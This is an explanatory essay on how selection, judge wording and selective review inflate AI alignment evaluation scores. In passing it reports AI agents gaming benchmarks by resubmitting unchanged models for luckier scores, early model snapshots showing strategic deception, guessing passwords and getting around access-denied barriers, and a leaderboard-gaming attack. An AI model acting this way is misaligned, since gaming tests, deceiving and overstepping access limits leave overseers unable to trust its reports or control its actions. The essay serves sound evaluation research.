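The developer should run both the repaired and unrepaired snapshots on new scenarios to separate a real repair from regression to the mean. Suppose the repaired snapshot fails 4.4% of them and the unrepaired one fails 5.8%. The repair then accounts for only 1.4 points of the apparent 3.0-point improvement. Even that is uncertain, because with 400 scenarios per snapshot, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. The developer would need several times as many scenarios to be confident that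 the repair did anything.

The scenarios have to be new to both snapshots, because the old ones include some that the unrepaired snapshot in particular happened to fail.

This comparison rules out regression, but the two snapshots may also differ in how much other training they received. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a baseline given the same transcripts but not the stories. Because only the stories differed, the comparison didn't depend on an earlier bad score.

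In some cases, regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation for a model's improvement even without a retest. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic reports that it has no results from the same evaluations for the final model, but it believes, based on similar scenarios in its own audits, that the final model behaves roughly like its other deployed models. The original result was probably not bad luck, because Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and traced most of it to the model's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which it later largely trained away. Without a retest, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

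### A published repair and its controls

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. The study measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed.

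The baseline score is open to regression to the mean. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the usable model with the most room to improve, which favours models whose scores were unluckily low. Suppose five equally flawed models each take a 200-question benchmark and would score 50% in the long run. The lowest measured score will be about 46%. If that score becomes the baseline, the same model, with no further training, will appear to have closed about 8% of the gap to a perfect score when it scores 50% on another run. The real error was probably smaller, because models from different companies really do differ and the researchers looked at several benchmarks together. They also required at least 25 scorable items per benchmark, and the selected benchmarks averaged about 200.

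The end point is inflated too, because the best result for each failure was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues state biases it upwards. Some agents also tried to exploit the noise in the scores. Of 39 methods that the researchers confirmed as cheating, 26 were resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent, in its reasoning, described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A resubmission of a method that already worked reached the top three on its leaderboard.

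The share of the gap closed is therefore a poor measure of how much the repairs achieved. But the study also includes a comparison that rules out regression to the mean as an explanation for the improvement. The researchers ran both the untrained and the repaired models through Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new scenarios and plays the user while a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. Nobody had used Petri results to choose the target models or the methods, so an untrained model that had only been unlucky on the benchmarks would not be expected to do badly in the audit. The repaired models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

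The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, with each model compared with its own untrained version on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to pick which of the leading methods to test further, so they treat it as a validation set and Petri as the real test.

Another experiment in the paper lacks this protection. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, this time searching for better scores on Petri audits. The best solution scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Regression to the mean in the baseline is a minor concern, because the researchers chose the checkpoint for its stage of training, not for a bad score. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the same audits that guided the search, so the true gap to the released model is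 probably wider than seven points.

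## Choices that would have gone differently with other results

The winner's curse and regression to the mean distort scores when a developer compares several candidates on one test. A developer can also overrate a single candidate if the results influence how the developer runs, corrects or reports the test. This can happen even if the developer tries only one version of the test, as long as other results would have led to other choices.

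### One test, run once, in good faith

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made this argument about psychology experiments. It concerns the *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect under study doesn't exist. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A test of a nonexistent effect should then come out significant only 5% of the time, which is its nominal false-positive rate. The argument runs as follows:

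1. A p-value is a claim about data that the researcher never saw. It describes how often such a result would turn up if someone repeated the experiment many times and there were no effect.
2. That frequency depends on the whole route from data to result, including which participants the researcher excludes and which groups the researcher compares.
3. Researchers often settle these details after seeing the data. Different data would have led them, just as reasonably, to a different comparison.
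4. Some of those other data sets would also have given a significant result, through the other comparison.
5. The true false-positive rate is therefore above 5%, even though the researcher ran only one test.

Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions are about health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women may be more sensitive to context. Suppose the researcher looks at the averages, sees a larger gap among men and tests only the men. If there is no real effect, the result will still be significant 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, nearly twice the nominal rate. Deliberately testing both groups and reporting the better result would give the same false-positive rate, because the averages already show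 which group has the larger gap.

Fishing, or p-hacking, is a deliberate search for results, but a researcher can let the data shape an analysis without searching or noticing the influence. Running several tests and reporting them all is a milder problem, because readers can count the tests and demand stronger evidence from each, such as a p-value below 0.025 when there are two. Nobody can count the comparisons that a researcher would have made with other data. A researcher accused of p-hacking may truthfully answer that they made only one comparison, but Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, replies that the problem remains if the data influenced which one they made.

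One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a study by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. Beall and Tracy told critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But an effect for red alone, or for pink alone, would also have fit that hypothesis. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, so a researcher could have cited a precedent for either comparison.

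Gelman and Loken ask researchers who insist they would have analysed any data in the same way why they didn't preregister the analysis, meaning commit to it publicly in advance. Preregistration is less of a safeguard in research that uses language models, because anyone with access to a model can run and revise the analysis immediately (*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, 2026). Others may say that a paper should report what the data showed, so different data should have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but the p-value loses its meaning if the analysis depends on the data. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant effect in a study of perception and political attitudes and repeated the study with the analysis fixed in advance. The new sample was big enough to detect an effect of that size more than 99% of the time,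 but the p-value was 0.59.

### What a few choices can do

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much such flexibility matters. They simulated experiments with two groups of 20 people and no real difference between the groups, 15,000 times for each kind of flexibility. They then counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value of 0.05 or less:

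| What the researcher can vary | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% (nominal) |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first three of these choices | 30.9% |
| All four choices | 60.7% |

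These rates apply to a researcher who finds a significant analysis whenever one exists. A researcher who runs a single analysis suggested by the data will usually have a rate between 5% and the figure in the table.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). The short report was accurate but left out a great deal. It described 20 participants, but the study had 34, and a third group had heard a children's song. The researchers had asked participants about a dozen other things and had checked for significance after every ten or so participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

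The simulations show how easily false positives can arise, not how often they do. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles cited the paper as a sign that the psychological literature contains a high rate of false positives. The rate also depends on how many researchers make these choices and how many of the effects they study are real.

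### The choices inside an alignment evaluation

Alignment evaluations seldom report p-values, but their standard errors also assume that the developer would have made the same choices whatever the results. In the running example, the standard error of 1.1 points describes how much the score would vary over new sets of 400 scenarios if the developer handled every set the same way. If a bad result would have made the developer replace the judge or discard scenarios, the true score may be further from the published one than the standard error suggests.

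Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, applied the forking-paths argument to research in which a language model labels the data, as a judge model does. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the most capable models and no attempt to get a particular answer, the conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses. A researcher who wanted a significant result could have found a model and a prompt that produced one for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Errors were most common close to the significance threshold, where the rate approached 70%. Judgements about whether a model passes a *release gate*, a result it must reach before its developer may deploy it, are probably also least reliable when its score is close to the gate.

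**The judge.** Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the instructions to a judge matter. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark once. A single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same answers under 12 differently worded prompts that all defined harm in the same way:

| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
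|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The standard error for a rate of 25% on 400 items is about 2.2 points, so DeepSeek's 24-point range is far larger than sampling error would explain. Most of the variation came from rewording. Calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" tended to make it stricter than calling it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could swap ranks depending on the wording. Wording mattered most for requests involving copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate, so a developer could defend any of the 12. Baumann and colleagues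 found that prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, so there may be no style of prompt that reliably avoids wrong conclusions.

Changing the judge can have similar effects. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time according to a rule-based judge. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with figures of 64% and 36%.

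Good reasons for a choice can still depend on the results. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, compared two judges on the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the turns as compliance with harmful requests, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. *MUSE* adopted GPT-5.2 for two reasons. The first was that GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the targets in the tests, which would have been true whatever the numbers were. The second was that GPT-5.2 was more conservative in labelling compliance, and this reason would have favoured GPT-4o if the numbers had been reversed.

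A developer may drop test scenarios because they are broken or so unrealistic that the model can tell it is being tested. Rubin (2017), discussing Gelman and Loken's argument, describes a close parallel in psychology, where researchers drop a question from a questionnaire because answers to it fit badly with the other answers in their sample. They might have kept the question with a different sample.

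Judgments of realism are unstable. *Measuring eval awareness* reports an experiment in which judge models picked the more realistic of two transcripts. They picked test transcripts more often when those came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers at Anthropic found that giving the auditing tool Petri real system prompts and code made its scenarios more convincing, but when the stakes were very high, the task itself was still the main obstacle to realism. A filter for realism would therefore probably remove many of the most serious scenarios.

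If a model scores badly at maximum reasoning effort, the developer can reasonably point out that few users choose that setting, but if it scores well, the developer can just as reasonably publish the score as the result of the hardest test.

**The combined score.** Suppose a developer runs each scenario five times, and the model misbehaves in 5% of runs, independently of the scenario. Averaging over all runs gives a failure rate of 5%. Counting a scenario as failed if any of its five runs went wrong gives 22.6%, and requiring a majority of bad runs gives 0.1%. Each rule is defensible. A developer combining scores for different behaviours can also justify reporting either the average or the worst.

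If a new model is no better than its predecessor on five independent evaluations, it will still score higher on at least one of them about 97% of the time, and the developer can make that one the headline. Anthropic opens the summary of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 5 with the automated behavioural audit, on which it calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date. The audit's breadth is a reason to lead with it whatever the result, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have done so if the result had been disappointing.

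### Checking only the failures

The easiest of these biases to calculate comes from deciding which results to check by hand. Suppose the model in the running example really fails 20 of the 400 scenarios. The judge catches 70% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No failure | 7.6 | 372.4 | 380 |
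| Total | 21.6 | 378.4 | 400 |

The judge flags about 22 transcripts, or 5.4%. This is close to the true rate of 5% because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. The developer then reads the flagged transcripts and clears the eight or so in which the model did nothing wrong, which leaves 14 failures, a reported rate of 3.5%. These corrections reduce the number of wrong labels from about 14 to 6, but they move the reported rate further from the true one, because the six failures the judge missed are among the 378 transcripts that nobody read.

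After a review of this kind, the reported failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of real failures that the judge catches. Testing more scenarios would make the figure more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The effect is worse if the developer reviews only the new model and compares it with an older, unreviewed figure. If the two models were equally good, the new one would show a failure rate of 3.5% and the old one 5.4%, so failures would appear to have fallen by about a third.

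Checking the unflagged transcripts is laborious because only six of the 378 are missed failures. A random sample of 100 would contain one or two of the six on average, and about 16% of the time it would contain none.

Discarding flawed scenarios also lowers the reported failure rate if the developer inspects only the failures, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a model fails 20 of 400 scenarios, or 5%, and one scenario in ten has a flaw that is unrelated to the model's behavior and would justify removing the scenario. A developer who inspects only the 20 failures will remove two of them and report 18 failures in 398 scenarios, or 4.5%. Inspecting all 400 would remove 40 scenarios and leave 18 failures in 360, which is still 5%.

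### When changing the test is right

Changing a test after seeing the results is often right, because the results may reveal that the test is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected many correct solutions. A developer who left such a test unchanged would be measuring the wrong thing. Looking at failures first is also efficient, because tests that reject correct answers will show up there. Gelman and Loken agree that the most valuable analyses often emerge only after researchers have worked with the data, and they don't want demands for statistical purity to "strait-jacket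 our science".

Correcting errors in only one direction biases the score. Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 problems, and all 82 flawed ones were among its 100 failures. Dropping them would raise its score from 80% to almost 96%. But the benchmark also had errors in the models' favour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. OpenAI didn't publish an adjusted score and stopped reporting the benchmark.

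OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for faults that let incorrect solutions pass as well as faults that make correct ones fail. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 286 for closer review. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was a test so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, while the agent-assisted review put this at 4.1%. A review of only failed attempts could easily have missed these tasks.

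A change is therefore easier to trust if the developer would have made it whatever the results, and if it applies to every model in the comparison. Anthropic did something close to this when it rewrote scenarios in Petri, added a filter for unrealistic ones, and ran a range of models with and without the changes. Signs that the model had recognised the test fell by a median of 47.3% for Claude models, while the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models.

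Developers sometimes correct results to their own disadvantage. Anthropic rechecked answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had got right on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and marked three of them wrong because the model had reached them in an unintended way. This lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

A harder asymmetry to remove is that failures lead developers to review a test more often than passes do. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test whose rubric expected the model to refuse certain changes to a booking. The model found a permitted way to achieve the same thing, and the test scored this as a failure. Anthropic described the behaviour in one document as exploiting a loophole and in another as creative problem solving, and a developer could write a defensible rubric around either description. Similarly, a developer investigates the bad scores from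 a judge that is too harsh but may not investigate the good scores from one that is too lenient. Even if every review is balanced, the errors that remain in a test after several releases will tend to be the ones that make the models look better.

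## How many choices a development cycle contains

How much selection inflates a model's score depends partly on how many candidates the developer compared. The largest developers describe testing during development but don't give that number. Their descriptions do show where alignment results influence training, and they allow a few lower bounds on the number of candidates. Open research projects and one public leaderboard provide better counts, though not of alignment tests at a large company.

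### What Anthropic reports about its snapshots

Anthropic has described its process in the most detail. In the "Iterative model evaluations" section of the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported testing for dangerous capabilities on multiple snapshots with full safety training, multiple "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidates. It generally ran every evaluation on every snapshot, with and without extended thinking where possible. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic gave nearly the same list and added that it ran agentic evaluations several times per snapshot.

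For Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic cut the section to a short paragraph explaining that snapshots exist and that published results come from the final one unless stated otherwise. The Opus 4.8 card (May 2026) has much the same paragraph, and in the Opus 5 card (July 2026) the heading is "Model evaluations". Anthropic continued to evaluate snapshots, however. Elsewhere in the Opus 5 card, it says that it generally evaluates multiple snapshots throughout training and that it tested Opus 5's alignment continuously during post-training. None of these passages gives the total number of snapshots evaluated.

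If "multiple" means at least two, Anthropic tested at least three snapshots of Opus 4.6 that had safety training, counting the final one. Helpful-only snapshots don't count as candidates because Anthropic wouldn't release them to the public. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* is consistent with this count. It says Anthropic drew a sample of 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one. Three is only a lower bound, and the true number could be much higher.

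Counting the snapshots mentioned in a card is unreliable. In one part of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says an "early" snapshot guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. In another, it attributes what appears to be the same incident to an "intermediate" snapshot. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the alignment section, and one of the faults it flagged was inconsistent references to snapshots.

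Testing many snapshots can also make a model look worse. Snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic considered every snapshot's scores, and many of the published dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. The winner's curse then makes the model look slightly more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. In an alignment test, the best score is the most reassuring one, so the same effect makes the model look safer than it is.

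### How the results feed back into training

Testing a snapshot inflates the evidence only if the result changes a decision. Anthropic documents such changes during the fine-tuning of the Claude 4 models. Its policy experts passed their findings to the fine-tuning team, and Anthropic reports that this improved the behaviour of later versions.

The Mythos Preview card gives a fuller account. Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit regularly during training. With earlier models, employees could use a snapshot as soon as tests of its abilities and safety during training showed that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour review with roughly a dozen lightweight checks before employees could use the model as an agent. An early version passed, and Anthropic made it available internally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal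 use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model, and adjusted training at several points with these behaviours in mind.

Anthropic made several changes to the recipe, but they are only partly the kind of choice that inflates a score. The worst incidents were discovered in real use. The audit had not shown clearly how severe the problem was, because it does not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. Correcting faults found in real use isn't choosing by audit score, so these corrections needn't inflate that score. However, Anthropic also extended the audit to cover more of this behaviour and added targeted tests before it published the results. People disagree about whether cycles like this amount to testing until the model passes.

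Anthropic writes that, except where marked, the alignment evaluations of Opus 5 don't share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. This guards against training on the test, but not against selecting models by their scores on it.

Even the company developing a model may be unable to count some of the choices. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic discloses this because a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests, a risk it judged insignificant in this case. It also warns that teams working to tight deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This is a statistical problem even if the model is honest, because a team that doesn't fully understand a repair to a scoring script can't easily tell whether it would have made the same repair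 if the results had been different.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI report

OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" for GPT-6 Astra. A model must pass them before employees can use it, and its deployment is then restricted for a period. A model that fails is a rejected candidate, but OpenAI doesn't report how many Astra models failed. It says its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of replies in reinforcement learning.

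OpenAI also reports how some of its tests relate to training, which is more useful than a count of snapshots. OpenAI created its test of whether a model respects warnings, such as an access-denied error, after Astra's training ended, as it did the automatic-reviewer test described earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of rollouts at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in 19%. For another test, which planted a forbidden shortcut in difficult hacking problems, OpenAI says only that it built no training environments specifically to target the test. Astra never attacked the shortcut, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it had already run the test on earlier versions of Astra.

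Google distinguishes "development evaluations" from "assurance evaluations", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through both. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024), developers use development evaluations to improve the model during training, while a group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations on held-out data and passes on only general findings. The model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) lists results for some of the internal safety evaluations conducted "during the development phase". Given Google's distinction, tests of that kind probably influenced developers' choices, so the published scores may be inflated. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also includes a commitment to check for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's lifecycle, but those checks don't measure alignment.

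For Grok 4.20, xAI used a judge model to detect undesirable behaviour during training and lower the reward for it. xAI also ran an automated alignment audit.

### Where alignment results enter

These accounts cover some stages of development better than others:

| Stage | What is documented | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Developers change the data to improve alignment and retrain after bad results | How many mixtures they try and drop |
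| Reward signals | Developers penalise undesirable behaviour during training and adjust how they grade it | How far test results guide the adjustments |
| Hyperparameters | Nothing about alignment | Whether developers look at alignment scores at all |
| Checkpoint | Developers test several, and a bad result can block internal use | Whether developers also rank checkpoints by alignment score |
| Release candidate | Developers run a full alignment assessment | How many rival candidates there are |
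| System prompt | OpenAI measured behaviour with and without added instructions | How many wordings developers try |

The published accounts show that developers use gates at the checkpoint stage, but not whether they rank snapshots by their alignment scores and release the best one. The difference matters a great deal because ranking produces much more inflation than a gate that rejects only clearly bad snapshots, such as the earlier requirement that a checkpoint score at least 93, which produces little.

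An alignment result can, at least in principle, change the decision about whether to release a model. Anthropic reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased in Opus 4.6, but that none reached levels that affected its assessment of whether to deploy the model.

Hyperparameters may involve many comparisons. These inflate the alignment score only if someone glances at a safety score before settling on a value.

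The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, is the easiest thing to vary because changing it requires no training. It can also have a large effect. When OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, adding a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer could try dozens of wordings in a day. Keeping the one with the best result would inflate the score of the model with that prompt, even if there were only one checkpoint.

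### Counts from open projects and a leaderboard

Researchers who publish their training methods reveal more of their choices. *Tülu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, describes how its researchers turned base models into assistants. They used one set of tests during development and another for the final evaluation. They compared data mixtures partly by safety scores, and found that removing the safety data made the model less safe but left most other skills unaffected.

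They also ran the same training recipe several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the training examples. The results varied noticeably, and they kept the best run for each model size. This is close to the example of equally good checkpoints, because there is no reason before training to expect one seed to do better than another. But the runs produced different models, so some of the differences in score may have been real.

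The institute's later *Olmo 3* (2025) goes further in publishing intermediate checkpoints along with the data and code. Outsiders can count and test these checkpoints, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. But publishing this material doesn't by itself reveal how many attempts the researchers abandoned, and those attempts are candidates too.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) contains the best-known count from a commercial setting. The study examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies could test unreleased models there privately and choose which results to make public. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to its April 2025 release of Llama 4. To show that luck matters, they submitted two identical copies of their own model and got different scores.

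LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied that a developer isn't treating others unfairly by submitting more models. It also objected to a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. It argued that the simulated variants differed in real quality, so much of the gain from choosing the best one was real. That is a sound objection to the size of the simulated effect, but it doesn't apply to the identical copies, whose scores differed only by chance.

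The count is also uncertain. The researchers identified who had made the unnamed models by asking the models, which don't always answer such questions correctly. A researcher at Google DeepMind disputed some of the figures for Google, saying that the company had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model for testing before release, and the lead researchers promised a correction. Meta's 27 variants are therefore an estimate of how many models the company submitted to Chatbot Arena, which measured what visitors liked, not alignment. Meta may have trained and discarded others. The count shows that a large developer can have dozens of versions of a model finished enough to show to the public, but not that developers compare as many on alignment tests.

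### The effective number of candidates

Counting every candidate overstates how much selection inflates a score, because many candidates resemble one another. The *effective number* of candidates is the number of equally good candidates with unrelated errors that would produce the same inflation. If the errors of 16 equally good checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives an inflation of 1.25 standard errors for the top-scoring checkpoint, about the same as for six unrelated candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is 0.56 standard errors, about the same as for two unrelated candidates.

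Real candidates come in families, because a developer saves many checkpoints from each recipe. Suppose it trains five recipes and tests 20 checkpoints of each, and all 100 candidates have a true score of 95. Half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, since they face the same scenarios. Another 40% is common to checkpoints from the same recipe, and the remaining 10% belongs to the individual checkpoint. The calculation has four steps:

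1. The common half raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no effect on which candidate wins.
2. Within one recipe, the best of 20 checkpoints gains √0.1 × 1.87, or about 0.59 standard errors.
3. The recipes' best scores vary by about 0.65 standard errors (√0.4, plus a little from the checkpoints), so the best of five recipes gains another 0.65 × 1.16, or about 0.76.
4. The total is 1.35 standard errors, or 1.5 points on the test with 400 scenarios.

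The 100 candidates produce the same inflation as seven unrelated candidates would. If the developer tested 200 checkpoints of each recipe instead of 20, the inflation would rise only to about 1.8 points. Doubling the number of recipes from five to ten, with 20 checkpoints each, would have nearly the same effect. The number of checkpoints is therefore a poor measure of selection pressure, and the number of times the developer went back and changed the training matters more.

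However, similar models don't always have similar errors in their scores, because their outputs are partly random. Suppose a checkpoint fails half the time on 40 of the 400 scenarios and never fails on the others. It fails 20 times on average, but the count typically varies by about three, or 0.8 points, from run to run. If the developer tests 16 exact copies of this checkpoint and keeps the best result, the score will be about 1.4 points too high, roughly the same inflation as from choosing the best of six unrelated candidates. Running every scenario five times and averaging the results would cut the inflation to about 0.6 points.

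Selection also inflates the alignment score less when the developer considers other qualities too. Suppose the developer ranks 16 equally good candidates by the sum of three equally noisy scores, for alignment, coding and helpfulness. If the errors are unrelated across both candidates and scores, the alignment score's inflation falls by a factor of √3, from 1.9 points to about 1.1.

### From a guessed count to a range

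The following figures illustrate the inflation in the running example, which has 400 scenarios, a true failure rate of 5%, and equally good candidates ranked by alignment score alone. They cover four guessed candidate counts and three degrees of similarity between candidates, and are not estimates for any real model. The count of 3 is the lower bound for Opus 4.6, and 27 is the number of variants attributed to Meta.

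| Candidates compared | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 points | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

For 100 unrelated candidates, the exact calculation gives an inflation of 2.5 points. A true failure rate of 5% would therefore appear as anything from about 4.7% to 2.5%. The inflation will be smaller if the candidates truly differ in alignment. If automated researchers try hundreds of recipes, the number of candidates could exceed the number in the table's last row.

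The estimate depends less on the guessed number of candidates than on how strongly their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds only 0.7 points to the estimate, whereas at 27 candidates, uncertainty about the correlation alone shifts it by up to 1.5 points. A developer could therefore narrow the range considerably by publishing the correlation, without revealing how many models it trained.

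## Choosing again and again on the same test

Developers select models in rounds. They score a snapshot, change the training in response, score the next snapshot on the same scenarios and keep the better one. Statisticians call this *adaptive reuse* of a test set. The earlier calculations mostly treat selection as a single choice from a batch of candidates. When developers work in rounds, later candidates depend on earlier results, so formulas for candidates chosen in advance no longer strictly apply. The luck in the score of the current best version, called the *incumbent*, also carries over from round to round, because the scenarios that happened to suit it are still in the test.

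### What the theory guarantees

For candidates fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine-learning contests, give the standard guarantee. If a developer tests *k* candidates on *n* scenarios, the probability that any measured score is further than ε from its true score is at most

2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

The error this guarantee allows for *k* candidates and *n* scenarios grows like the square root of (log *k*)/*n*, so it rises slowly as candidates are added. With 400 scenarios, a developer can be 95% sure that all 16 scores are within 9.0 points of the truth, or all 100 scores within 10.2 points. Both figures are far above the 1.9 points of average inflation for 16 equal checkpoints because the guarantee has to hold for the unluckiest score in the batch and for every possible failure rate, including those near 50%, where the noise is largest.

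When each choice depends on earlier results, using new scenarios every time is safe but leaves fewer for each choice. A developer with 400 scenarios and 16 successive choices would have 25 for each, which raises the standard error in the running example from 1.1 points to 4.4. In general, the error is proportional to the square root of *k*/*n* for *k* choices and *n* scenarios. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that reusing all the data for every choice and taking the plain average does no better in the worst case. The amount of data needed still grows in proportion to the number of choices, whereas for choices fixed in advance it grows with the logarithm of that number.

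Blum and Hardt demonstrate the worst case with an attack on a contest that has hidden yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. For a test of 400 questions, the expected scores are roughly as follows:

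| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 81% | 50% |

The best single list shows the ordinary winner's curse, which levels off. The vote keeps gaining because it uses what every earlier score revealed.

These results show the worst case, not what a developer should expect. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and uses the scores only to recover the answers, whereas an alignment developer already knows which behaviour is correct and changes the training for reasons that usually have some merit.

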